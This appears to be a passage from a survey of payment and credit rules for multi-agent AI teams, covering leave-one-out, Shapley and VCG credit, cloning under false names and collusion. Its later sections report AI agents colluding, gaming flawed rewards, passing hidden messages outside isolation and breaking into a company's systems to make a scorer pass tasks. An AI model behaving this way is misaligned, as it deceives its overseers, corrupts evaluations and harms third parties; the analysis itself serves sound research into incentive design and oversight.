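The two agents cannot share this information through forecasts, even if both want to. An agent that sees only its own bit honestly forecasts 0.5, the same as the previous forecast, so its teammate learns nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus because the agents agree immediately, although they could still find the answer by combining their bits. They prove that this cannot happen when signals are independent given the truth. In that case, once no agent's remaining information is worth more than *ε* under the logarithmic score, the remaining information of all *n* agents together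 is worth at most *nε*.

The designer can let agents report the bits themselves, which is easy for agents that communicate in words. The aggregator can then combine the bits correctly, but the first speaker still earns nothing.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either. A single fair bit leaves the forecast at one half, so it has no value under any rule. Chen and Waggoner prove more generally that two such bits are complements in every decision problem if they are independent and each is 1 with the same probability, between 0.25 and 0.75. So no scoring rule can make every set of signals substitutes, except trivial rules under which a signal's value never falls. For less extreme cases, they suggest a rule that rewards information more heavily near the starting forecast than further away.

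An agent can also reveal some of its information immediately and delay the rest. In a case adapted from Chen and Waggoner, the team makes two calls, each worth 1 point. Both agents know the answer to the first, and the second depends on two fair bits, one held by each agent. A speaks first and third, and B reports everything it knows in between. If A reveals everything at once, it earns 0.5 for the first call, and B earns 0.5 for completing the second. If A reveals nothing until the end, B earns 0.5 for the first call and A earns 0.5 for the second. A does best by announcing the shared answer immediately and holding back its bit until the end. It then earns 0.5 for each call, and B earns nothing.

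A different baseline can remove the reason to wait. This table compares three ways to pay for the two bits.

| Payment rule | First speaker | Second speaker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market scoring rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The designer computes leave-one-out credit after both agents have reported. Removing either report would leave the team guessing, so each agent gets a credit of 0.5 for reporting. If a late answer lowers the team's result, the delay also lowers the agent's credit.

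The two payments add up to twice the team's gain, which can lead agents to spend too much on information. Suppose each agent must spend 0.4 to obtain its bit. An agent that expects its teammate to obtain the other bit will spend 0.4 to earn 0.5, so the team can spend 0.8 for a gain of 0.5. As in the earlier example of three costly tests, the reward measures the effect of only one agent's change at a time.

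Under the Shapley value, each agent would earn only 0.25 and would rightly decline to spend 0.4. Conitzer shows that honesty is also still an equilibrium under this rule, and the payments add up to the team's gain. But the rule can discourage worthwhile work when costs differ. If one bit costs 0.3 and the other 0.1, the team should obtain both, but the agent with the higher cost would earn only 0.25 and so lose 0.05.

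### When a teammate repeats the information

Leave-one-out credit can give an agent a reason to keep information from its teammates. Suppose A has the result of a test that is right 80 percent of the time, and B has no evidence yet. A can send the result to the aggregator alone or to B as well. If A tells B, B can choose a useful follow-up check and report both findings, which raises the team's accuracy to 90 percent.

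| A's choice | Team accuracy | A's pay if the designer deletes only A's report | A's pay if the designer replays the episode from A's silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells only the aggregator | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tells the aggregator and B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

If A tells B and the designer then deletes A's report, the aggregator still gets A's result from B's report. Accuracy stays at 0.9, so A earns nothing. If A doesn't tell B, A earns 0.3 but the team loses 0.1.

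The fault lies in the baseline. Let *m* be what A sends, *r*(*m*) what B reports after A's choice, and ∅ silence. Deleting A's report pays A

G(m, r(m)) − G(∅, r(m))

and the second term changes with A's message. Replaying the episode from A's silence, with B responding as it normally would, pays

G(m, r(m)) − G(∅, r(∅))

Now the second term is the same whatever A sends, so A's best choice is also the best choice for the team. In the example, telling B raises A's pay from 0.3 to 0.4.

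The replay must begin before A's first message, and B must be free to act differently in it. If B would have run A's test itself after hearing nothing, the baseline is 0.8, and A earns 0.1 for telling B and 0 for telling only the aggregator. A's pay is lower because the team needed A less, but A still gains by sharing with B.

Conitzer's analysis explains why a report that teammates repeat earns nothing under leave-one-out credit. Conitzer proves that leave-one-out credit is the only payment rule with two properties. First, an agent that is the only one to report anything receives the full improvement it makes. Second, a lone agent that reports two facts receives what the first would earn alone, plus what the second would earn if teammates had already reported the first. If the two facts are the same, the second payment must be zero.

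Under the market scoring rule, by contrast, if A publishes its test result first, A earns the full 0.3 and B earns nothing for repeating it. Paying in sequence thus protects an agent's credit when others repeat its information, but underpays the agent when others will complete that information. A replay also protects A from B's repetition, but it gives neither agent credit for a fact that both discovered independently.

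### Keeping bad news from a teammate

An agent may conceal news because sharing it would affect how hard its teammates work. In Blanes i Vidal and Möller's model, team members hide evidence against the project they initially prefer. They describe a conflict between adaptation (choosing the better project) and motivation.

Suppose two agents split a project's result equally, and the result is the project's productivity times their total effort. Each agent's payoff is its share minus *e*²/2, where *e* is its own effort, so an agent that expects productivity *p* chooses an effort of *p*/2. Both agents initially expect the favourite project's productivity to be 8. Agent A then finds proof that the favourite's productivity is only 4 and the alternative's is 5.

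- If A discloses the proof, the team switches to the alternative and both agents choose an effort of 2.5. The result is 25, and each agent keeps 12.5 − 3.125 = 9.375.
- If A conceals it, the team stays with the favourite. A chooses an effort of 2, while B still expects a productivity of 8 and chooses 4. The result is 24, and A keeps 12 − 2 = 10.

A therefore conceals the proof, although this reduces B's payoff from 9.375 to 4 and the combined payoff from 18.75 to 14. B can't infer the bad news from A's silence if B expects A to disclose everything and evidence for either project was equally likely to turn up. A would disclose if the alternative's productivity were above about 5.16, because A would then gain more from the better project than it would lose from B's lower effort.

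This result depends on the assumption that effort achieves more on a more productive project. If effort added the same amount to output whichever project the team chose, bad news wouldn't change how hard B worked, and A would disclose it to get the better project. The model also assumes that a contract cannot specify effort. If it could, A would not need to keep B optimistic.

Paying each agent the whole result instead of half doesn't solve the problem. The agents would then work twice as hard, and A would get 40 by concealing the proof and 37.5 by disclosing it, because A benefits from B's extra effort without bearing its cost. If A instead receives the result minus both agents' effort costs, it gets 8 by concealing the proof and 25 by disclosing it. A designer of AI teams can apply this by deducting every agent's computation from the result used to set each agent's reward.

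Blanes i Vidal and Möller consider paying for disclosure directly. Under a contract modelled on Groves's, if only one member reveals evidence for the alternative, the others pay that member. In the example with equal shares, a payment of 0.625 from B would be enough to make A disclose. But B won't pay more than the 9.375 it earns from the project. If the team had expected the favourite to have a productivity of 20, A would get 22 by concealing its evidence, and B would have to pay 12.625 to make up the difference. The contract can still work if evidence is common enough, because a member that discloses also avoids having to pay a teammate for disclosing alone.

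Another remedy is to let an outsider choose the alternative unless someone presents evidence for the favourite. Members then can't protect the favourite by staying silent, so they have no reason to hide evidence against it. But the team works on the less promising project whenever nobody finds evidence. Blanes i Vidal and Möller therefore recommend giving the outsider only as much control over the decision as full disclosure requires.

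In Blanes i Vidal and Möller's model with equal shares and identical members, larger teams find it harder to share information because each member has more colleagues to keep motivated. Their later analysis, *Project selection and execution in teams* (2016), allows a wider range of contracts and shows that the conditions for the best choice of both project and effort can become easier to meet as a team grows. The effect of team size therefore depends on which contracts are available.

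Agents can have the same reason to hide good news. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies partners who privately know whether their own work has succeeded. As the deadline approaches, successful partners stop revealing their success so that the others keep working.

An informed agent might also exaggerate a project's prospects to make its teammates work harder. *How to share it out* (Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, 2014) shows that dividing the team's output according to a ranking of members' efforts can restore honest reports and efficient effort. The ranking can be noisy, but the team must be able to verify it. Computation logs could provide such a ranking for AI agents, although an agent rewarded for using more computation might waste it.

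## What happens when several agents hold the same information?

Suppose agents A and B have both read a log file that shows whether the component is faulty. The team is always right and scores 1 if at least one of them reports; otherwise it guesses, with an expected score of 0.5. When both report, deleting A's report leaves B's, so the score stays at 1 and A's leave-one-out credit is 1 − 1 = 0. B's credit is also zero, although the two agents together raised the expected score by 0.5. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, use a similar case, with two sellers of identical data, to argue that leave-one-out credit undervalues overlapping information.

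Lying still lowers A's credit. If A contradicts B and the aggregator chooses between their reports at random, accuracy falls to 0.5 and A's credit is −0.5. Silence earns A zero, the same as telling the truth. Honesty is therefore only weakly best, and any penalty for reporting, even for the computation needed to write the message, makes silence better for an agent that expects its teammate to speak.

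### Leaving the report to someone else

Suppose sending a report reduces an agent's reward by 0.1. An agent then gains 0.4 by reporting if no one else does, and loses 0.1 by reporting if anyone else does. Diekmann (1985) introduced this kind of game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of diffusion of responsibility, and noted that it has no dominant strategy. For each agent there is an equilibrium in which only that agent acts, but Diekmann (1993) points out that groups usually can't reach one of these without coordinating.

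There is also an equilibrium in which all the agents behave alike, each staying silent with probability *q*. With *N* informed agents, each is indifferent between reporting and silence when

q^(N−1) × 0.5 = 0.1

The left-hand side is the chance that all the others stay silent, multiplied by what a report is then worth.

| Agents that know the answer | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports | Team accuracy |
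|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

The team does worse as more of its members know the answer. Switching to the shared reward changes none of these numbers, because the two rewards have the same equilibria. According to *Cooperation as a volunteers dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, the problem persists even among close relatives, whose relatedness gives them a strong common interest in biological settings.

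Reducing what an agent gives up by volunteering helps only partly. Bergstrom's *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (2012) considers a version in which many may volunteer but only one has to act. In the log-file example, the chance that nobody volunteers would then be 1.2 percent with two informed agents and 5.7 percent with ten, so it still rises with group size. Larger rewards also help. If the designer doubles every reward while a report still takes 0.1 off the agent's payoff, the chance that ten informed agents all stay silent falls from 17 percent to 8 percent.

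The simplest fix is to coordinate the agents, either by naming one to report what the log file contains or by letting them see whether a report has already arrived. The named agent gains 0.5 by reporting, which exceeds the 0.1 deducted for sending the report, and the team is always right. Without such a rule, copies of one model with the same prompt may find it especially hard to decide which one should report.

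### Second checkers

Sometimes the designer wants both reports, because a second checker may catch what the first one misses. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains teams of language models with leave-one-out credit, partly to discourage free-riding. But under such credit, the second checker earns nothing whenever the first one catches the error.

Suppose two checkers each catch 90 percent of faults, independently of each other, and neither raises false alarms. If half of all components are faulty, the team's accuracy is 0.95 with one checker and 0.995 with two, so leave-one-out credit gives each checker 0.045 on average when both check. If a check takes effort equivalent to 0.05 points, a checker that expects the other to check will skip its own check. Skipping is the right choice if a missed fault loses the team only one point. If it loses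 five points, the second check is worth 0.225, and leave-one-out credit rises to match, provided the designer's score counts each missed fault as a five-point loss.

Even then the second checker has little to learn from. Its credit is nonzero for only the 4.5 percent of components where the first checker misses a fault and the second catches it. If the first checker never fails during training, the second always earns zero and may learn to approve components without looking at them. It would then be no use if the first checker failed in deployment.

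A designer can make up for this by calculating an agent's credit as if its colleague were sometimes missing. In the log-file example, if the designer removes B's report half the time before calculating A's credit, A earns 0.5 in those cases and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.25, which is A's Shapley value when there are two agents.

### Three ways to divide the credit

The earlier comparison of payment rules covered two complementary bits. The next table extends it to the case where both agents know the answer. In both cases, the agents together add 0.5.

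| Payment rule | Both agents know the answer (first, second) | Each agent holds one of two bits needed together (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out credit | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Leave-one-out credit gives too little total reward for duplicate information and too much for complementary information, while the market scoring rule makes rewards depend on who reports first. The Shapley value avoids both problems and nearly removes the volunteer's dilemma. With two informed agents, each earns at least 0.25 for a report that costs 0.1, so both always report. With ten agents, each reports about half the time, and all stay silent only 0.1 percent of the time.

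With ten informed agents, this reliability takes five reports on average. Their total cost is 0.5, which equals the team's entire gain from knowing the answer. Each agent compares the cost of a report with its share of the credit, but part of that share comes from its teammates' rewards rather than from a better result.

For the same reason, Shapley credit can steer an agent toward the wrong task. Suppose B already knows the answer to a question worth 0.5 to the team, and A has time to investigate either that question or a new one worth 0.2. Under leave-one-out credit, A earns nothing for repeating B's work and 0.2 for the new question. Under the Shapley value, A earns 0.25 for repeating B's work and still only 0.2 for the new question, so it repeats the work and the team misses out on 0.2. Shapley credit rewards work that would help a team whose members are often missing. It therefore suits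 a designer who needs backups, but it is no longer factored.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

Deleting one agent at a time can also mislead when agents depend on one another. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) object that COMA treats each agent as an independent unit. Their method replaces the actions of whole groups with default actions, uses a learned critic to estimate the effect, and averages an agent's marginal contributions over many groups. It samples the groups because their number grows too quickly to try them all. In tests on StarCraft II, the method outperformed earlier ones, and its lead was largest in the hardest battles.

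Averaging over groups doesn't help agents that haven't started cooperating. If two agents hold complementary bits and neither is reporting, the first to start gets no credit under leave-one-out or the Shapley value, because the team still has to guess when it has only one bit. So an agent that learns by trial and error gets no sign that its bit could be useful.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, address this problem for teams of simulated rovers, where an observation counts only if enough rovers are near the same point. Their reward adds imaginary copies of a rover to the team and divides the gain by the number of copies:

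D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n extra copies of i) − G(z)] / n

If an observation is worth 1 and needs three rovers, a rover alone at the point would need two imaginary copies, so it earns ½. When a second rover arrives, one copy is enough, and each rover earns 1. Under the ordinary difference reward, both would earn nothing until the third arrived. With the copies, rovers earn credit for partial progress, which makes the full solution easier to discover.

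But this reward gives agents credit for results that never happened. For example, if an observation takes three rovers and two rovers are waiting at each of two points, one extra copy would complete either observation. Every rover therefore gets a reward of 1 while the team scores 0. A rover that moved to the other point would complete a real observation but still get 1, so it has no incentive to move. The ordinary difference reward would give it 1 for moving and 0 for staying.

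A copy of A also only repeats A's bit, but the team needs B's. Later versions for mixed teams therefore use hypothetical partners of other types. A designer could similarly credit A for what its bit would be worth if B reported too, but would then have to reward A even when B never reports.

### When agents' costs are private

If the designer doesn't know what a report costs each agent, the payment rule also has to keep the agents honest about their costs. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) study this problem in markets for training data, where the buyer decides how much data to take from each seller based on the costs they report. In *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, they argue that sellers have a reason to misstate their costs if the buyer pays them by leave-one-out credit or the Shapley value.

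Suppose A and B can each run a perfect test of the component, at a cost of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and the designer hires whichever reports the lower cost. Without A, the designer would have hired B and been just as accurate, so A's leave-one-out credit is zero. A would therefore rather claim a cost above 0.2 so that B runs the test. B would also earn zero credit for testing, so it has the same reason to exaggerate its cost.

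A VCG payment also counts the other agent's costs. Hiring A saves B a cost of 0.2, so A receives 0.2 and keeps 0.1 after covering its own cost. A can't raise its payment by overstating its cost, and it could lose the job. Fan and colleagues also consider a payment rule based on the economist Roger Myerson's work. They prove that it is the cheapest rule that keeps sellers honest and willing to take part. When the buyer's choice of data is unconstrained, the two rules pay the same amounts.

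Both rules make agents honest about their costs, but they assume the quality of each agent's data is known. They give an agent no reason to report its test result truthfully, so the designer has to reward accuracy separately.

### Clones and split identities

These calculations assume a fixed list of agents, but an agent that can open several accounts or start subagents can add to it. If A reports the log file's contents a second time under another name, each of the three identical reports has a Shapley value of 0.167, so A's total rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and B's falls from 0.25 to 0.167. A now gets the credit whenever either of its names joins before B, which happens in two-thirds of the possible orders.

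Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study teams in which each contribution is worth less as the group grows. They prove that, under the Shapley value, an agent's total payoff rises with every clone it adds, and that the first clone adds the most. The total approaches what the agent would earn alone, which is 0.5 here.

Leave-one-out credit doesn't reward cloning, because copies make one another redundant. If A alone had read the log file, cloning itself would lower its reward from 0.5 to zero. But the same rule rewards an agent for splitting complementary information across several names. An agent that holds both bits and reports them under one name gets 0.5. If it reports each bit under a different name, each name gets 0.5, as two separate holders would, for a total of 1. With ten facts that are useful only together,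 it could get 5 for information worth 0.5.

Under the Shapley value, an agent gains nothing by splitting into several identities if no one else contributes, since the total stays at 0.5, but it can still take credit from a partner. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which two providers are both essential and each receives half the payment. If one of them divides its data between two names, both essential, its combined share rises to two-thirds. This example proves that no rule can pay every reported identity its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable.

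Neither trick works against the market scoring rule if an agent reports under its different names consecutively, because the intermediate payments cancel. However, in a market that allows each agent only one report, a second name lets an agent report twice, which makes the earlier trick of misleading teammates and then correcting them possible again.

VCG loses its guarantee too. Suppose B needs two machines and would earn 10 from the pair, while A would earn 6 from each. If A enters once and reports honestly, it gets both machines, pays 10 and keeps 2. If A enters under two names that each bid 10 for one machine, both names win and neither pays anything. Neither pays because, without it, the other bidders' best total reported value would still be 10, which A's other name already gets. A could win both machines this way even if they were almost worthless to it.

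An agent can also use false names to collect extra payments for passing information along. In *Characterizations of Network Auctions and Generalizations of VCG*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues study auctions in which buyers hear of a sale only through their neighbours. Suppose B values the item at 1 and can hear of the sale only from A, who doesn't want it. VCG gives A a payment of 1 for telling B. If A inserts a false name between itself and B, removing either A or the false name would cut B off, so VCG pays 1 for each and A collects 2. Xiao and colleagues design a mechanism that prevents such attacks, but it doesn't always sell to the highest bidder.

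The size of the gains depends on how the agents' information overlaps. In simulated data markets with eight providers, Burnat and Davidson had one provider divide its data among three names. Its Shapley pay rose to 1.60 times the honest amount, and to 1.74 times when it also duplicated examples. Under leave-one-out credit, the three-way split earned 0.41 times the honest amount, with a standard error of 0.36. The examples mostly overlapped, so the split did not multiply pay as it does with the two bits, which are useful only together.

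### Payments that resist copying

Any rule that makes cloning unprofitable has to pay honest agents very little for a fact that many of them know. Let *pₖ* be what each identity earns when *k* identities report the same fact. Adding one clone is unprofitable only if

2pₖ₊₁ ≤ pₖ

so pay per identity must at least halve with each additional report. If a sole reporter earns 0.5, each of ten reporters can earn at most about 0.001. The designer can't pay ten honest agents more than this without also making it profitable for one agent to use several names. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version for anonymous sellers, in which payments cannot both resist copying and add up to the total.

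The Banzhaf value gives an agent exactly this maximum. It averages the agent's marginal contribution over all possible groups of teammates, weighting every group equally. If A clones itself beside B, the combined reward of A and its clone stays at 0.25, and each further clone lowers the combined reward. The Banzhaf value also removes the gain from splitting in the examples above. With ten informed agents, when each report lowers the sender's reward by 0.1, all ten stay silent about 2 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent under leave-one-out credit and 0.1 percent under the Shapley value. But A's first clone still cuts B's reward from 0.25 to 0.125, so an agent could use free clones to lower a rival's reward.

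Two other remedies reduce Shapley payments. Agarwal and colleagues lower a seller's pay according to how closely its data resembles everyone else's. With the weakest penalty that stops agents from profiting by cloning themselves, A and B would earn 0.125 each for reporting the log file, so half of the 0.5 would go unpaid even though both were honest. If A cloned itself, its total would fall to 0.083. The "Robust Shapley value" of Han, Wooldridge and colleagues gives less weight to small groups, and it also may not pay out the full gain. It doesn't depend on detecting copies, so an agent can gain only slightly by disguising them with small changes.

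A fee for each identity can stop cloning without reducing the credit. In the log-file example, a fee just above 0.083 would make A's first clone unprofitable under the Shapley value. Under leave-one-out credit, it would take a fee of 0.5 to stop an agent from splitting two complementary bits across identities, which is all that an honest holder of both bits earns.

In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) make each participant's fee depend on what it gains. Every participant supplies data and also buys a model trained on everyone's data. If a participant's own data gives a model 70 percent accuracy and the joint model reaches 90 percent, it pays for the 20-point improvement. A clone has to buy a model too, and its fee offsets what it earns from the copied data. The proof assumes that participants' data are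 complementary, and the scheme doesn't suit agents that supply information but have no use for the result.

Burnat and Davidson instead group similar submissions before calculating credit. Each group counts as one contributor, and its members divide the payment. In their simulations, this reduced the pay of a provider that submitted duplicate data under false names from 1.74 to 0.96 times the honest amount. It did nothing against a provider that divided its data into parts with no overlap, whose pay stayed at 1.61 times the honest amount. When the grouping was too loose, it combined independent providers and let the one with several names claim more of their joint payment. Stricter similarity thresholds worked for images and looser ones for text.

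Grouping wouldn't help with the log file either. A's two reports and B's report would form one group worth 0.5, and equal shares would again give A 0.33. The designer has to know that two of the names belong to A. Burnat and Davidson cite John Douceur's argument that a distributed system cannot prevent false identities without a trusted authority or some scarce resource. A company that runs all its own agents can record which agent started which, but an open platform needs identity checks, which cost money and take away participants' anonymity. Even reliable identity records would not stop agents with different owners from agreeing to split their reports the same way.

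## Can agents collude to raise one another's credit?

Collusion here means that agents coordinate their reports to raise their combined reward instead of helping the team. The proof that a difference reward keeps an agent aligned with its team covers only one agent at a time. Agent *i* cannot change its own baseline *b*(*z₋ᵢ*), which depends only on what the other agents do, but another agent *j* can. Two agents can therefore both earn more by lowering each other's baselines, without improving the team's result. VCG payments have a similar weakness.

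### A project that should not go ahead

Suppose three agents must decide on a project that is worth +5 each to agents 1 and 2 and −20 to agent 3, after costs. The total is −10, so they should reject it. Under the Clarke rule, the usual form of VCG, the project goes ahead if the reported values add up to zero or more. Only pivotal agents, those whose reports change the decision, pay for their effect on the others.

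In this table, agent 3 always reports −20.

| Reports of agents 1 and 2 | Decision | Who pays | Payoffs of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Reject | Agent 3 pays 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 and 5 | Approve | Agent 1 pays 15 | −10 and 5 |
| 50 and 50 | Approve | Nobody | 5 and 5 |

Agent 1 loses 10 if it exaggerates alone. If agent 2 exaggerates too, the project would go ahead even without agent 1's report, because 50 − 20 is positive. Agent 1 is therefore not pivotal and incurs no penalty, and the same is true of agent 2. Each gains 5 while agent 3 loses 20, so the group has chosen a project that reduces its total value by 10.

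The pact needs no enforcement because once agent 2 reports 50, agent 1 gets 5 whether it reports 50 or its true value. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, but here it does no better than lying. Agent 1's lie saves agent 2 from paying 15.

### Two reports that are useful only together

Agents can do something similar with evidence. Agents A and B from the earlier example have both read the log file, and each receives a leave-one-out credit of zero if both report the answer plainly.

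Now suppose they agree on a code. A sends a randomly chosen key, such as "7 means faulty and 4 means safe", and B sends only the number 7. Together the messages give the right answer, so the team still scores 1. If the designer deletes either message, the aggregator has to guess and expects 0.5. The pair's combined credit is

(G − G₋A) + (G − G₋B) = 2G − G₋A − G₋B

where *G₋A* is the team's result without A's report. With plain reports this is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and with the code it is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The pair now earns twice what the log file is worth to the team.

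This collusion works only if the aggregator interprets the messages together, as a language model reading free text can. It would fail under a majority vote on "safe" or "faulty", because if the answer lies only in whether two votes match, counting them would produce the right decision half the time. The key must also change from case to case. If 7 always meant "faulty", an aggregator that learns from experience could work out the answer from B's number alone.

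The team's decisions are as good as before when every message arrives, but the team no longer has a backup when one is lost. If each message independently fails to arrive 10 percent of the time, accuracy is 0.995 with plain reports and 0.905 with the code. The credits also mislead the designer, because they make both agents look indispensable when the two are interchangeable.

This pact doesn't need enforcement either, because under a difference reward an agent acting alone can gain only by raising the team's result, which is already as high as it can be. A earns 0.5 whether it sends the key or the plain answer, although the plain answer would cut B's credit to zero. If the aggregator misread the code 10 percent of the time, each agent would earn 0.4, and A could raise its own credit to 0.5 by sending the plain answer. Difference rewards therefore give an agent a reason to break a pact that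 harms the team if its honesty alone would repair the damage. The Clarke rule gives no such reason in the project example, because it relies on reported values instead of a measured result.

### What theory rules out

No choice of VCG baseline can prevent such pacts in general. In *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, Green and Laffont (1979) prove that no rule can always choose the efficient decision and also make honesty a dominant strategy for every group of agents. This is impossible even if honesty only has to be dominant for individuals and for groups of one particular size, whatever size above one is chosen.

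Green and Laffont measure a group's gain by its members' total payoff, which assumes that members can compensate one another. A related requirement, group strategy-proofness, does not allow for side payments. Its weaker form requires that no group can make every member better off by misreporting. The Clarke rule fails even this weaker form, since agents 1 and 2 both gain by misreporting in the project example.

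Side payments make more collusive agreements profitable. In the earlier example with two jobs, A and B pay charges of 3 and 6, and C gets no job. If C reports that neither job would earn it anything, the assignment stays the same but the charges fall to 0 and 3. A and B together save 6 and can pay C a share of it.

Agents that would otherwise lose can collude too. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe a sale of two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, while two others each value a single licence at $0.5 billion. The two small bidders should lose, but if each bids $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing. The earlier example of one agent bidding under two names works the same way.

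Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can never profit from such a pact if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. Other pacts can still be profitable under this condition. The platform's two jobs are substitutes, yet A and B can profit by paying C to bid low. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that VCG is a "lovely and elegant reference point" but an unlikely design for real auctions.

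An agreement to collude is more dangerous when its members have no reason to break it. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) shows that a cartel unable to control its members' bids can eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the cartel's chosen winner can safely bid its full value, so a member who breaks the agreement would have to pay at least that much to win. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner must bid low to make a profit, so another member can win by bidding slightly more.

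Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, study players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. They call an efficient agreement "coalition-proof" if it is self-enforcing. Being self-enforcing requires more than that no player has a reason to deviate alone. Honest reporting fails this test in the project example because agents 1 and 2 can agree to exaggerate, and neither then gains by backing out.

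Green and Laffont also give some grounds for optimism. To collude safely, agents 1 and 2 need a good idea of what agent 3 will report. If agent 3 reports −60, the project still goes ahead, but agents 1 and 2 are now each pivotal and pay 10 for something worth 5 to them. A bigger exaggeration makes approval more certain and mistakes more costly. In Green and Laffont's model of a large population, two agents that each value a project at 1 can expect to gain only about 0.04 in total when the population is 100, and 0.004 when it is 10,000. Profitable coalitions become unlikely if they are smaller than the sixth root of the population. But the sixth root of a million is 10, so the result offers little reassurance about a team of five or ten AI agents.

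### Could learning agents find these pacts?

Agents that learn separately by trial and error would struggle to find the project pact, because it is profitable only if both report more than 15. If one agent jumps to 50 alone, it loses 10. If both raise their reports gradually, they lose money along the way. When both report 12, for instance, the project goes ahead and each agent pays 8 for something worth 5.

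The coded reports have no such barrier. If A starts sending a vague message while B still gives the plain answer, A's credit stays at zero and B's rises to 0.5. Because A's own reward is the same either way, the agents could drift into the pact by chance.

Some reward rules give one agent a direct interest in another's credit. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner directs a team of language-model workers. Each worker receives leave-one-out credit, and the planner receives a reward proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This discourages the planner from giving two workers the same task, which is usually good. But if two workers have both read the same log file, the planner earns more by having each report part of the answer than by having both report all of it.

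Most evidence of collusion without an agreement concerns prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that sellers using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, can settle permanently on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms with memory divided up markets without communicating. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model accurately stated its cooperative intent, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose stated reasoning best matched its pricing also kept its prices above the competitive level.

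Price collusion is only partly comparable to collusion over team credit. A seller in a cartel can gain immediately by undercutting the others, so the cartel depends on its members valuing future profits. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another. Impatience would not break the coded-report pact, because an agent gains nothing by leaving it.

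### Experiments with teams and reviewers

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied collusion within teams of language models that shared a goal, such as dividing up software tasks. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, then compared each team with an otherwise identical one that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models, each with ten matched random seeds.

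The private channel raised a language-model judge's collusion score by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. But the agents' actions did not reliably favour the pair. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with "coalition advantage", which compares how far the pair and their teammates fell short of the best reward each could have obtained. It rose by an average of 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19. For one model, GPT-4.1-mini, it rose significantly, by 2.18, in a larger test, but the researchers had chosen that model because its earlier result was high.

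The increase in collusive talk may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues present, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicate work. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra communication channel.

Language models collude much more readily when someone assigns them to a group meant to collude. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference where 50 agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's work for ten rounds. Two rings of five agents could give their members' papers the top score, and models from two families did so in 83 to 100 percent of cases.

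Ring members also marked down outsiders' papers. Under one set of submission rules, DeepSeek agents in a ring did so 75 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for agents outside the rings. This was partly strategic, since ring members were instructed to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. When the researchers told them to count only their own papers, the rate fell to 39 percent, still well above the outsiders' 12 percent. Membership itself seems to have affected how the agents treated others, an effect that would not show up in an analysis of rewards alone.

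Agents can also approve one another's work without agreeing to do so. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied pairs of agents that each completed a task and then checked the other's work, over ten episodes. The rules allowed an agent to accept the work only after receiving its partner's complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. But both agents received 10 points for every verdict that matched whether the work was correct. Since it was correct about 87 percent of the time, accepting without the log earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

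Before training, both agents accepted without the logs in 65 percent of episodes. They never did so in the first episode, but learned from feedback that following the rule was usually counted as a mistake. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although accepting earned each agent a higher reward whatever its partner did. The result is better evidence that agents learn to exploit a flawed team reward than that they make agreements with each other.

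Luo and colleagues also recount a real incident from July 2026. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they began leaving messages in a package repository, a store of software components, and together broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. An investigation by the evaluator METR found that they were trying to make the scoring system mark unsolvable tasks as passed. No human directed the intrusion, so agents can evidently organise themselves to raise a score. However, none of these experiments rewarded agents for their marginal contributions and tested whether they learned to make their reports depend on each other.

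### Countermeasures and their costs

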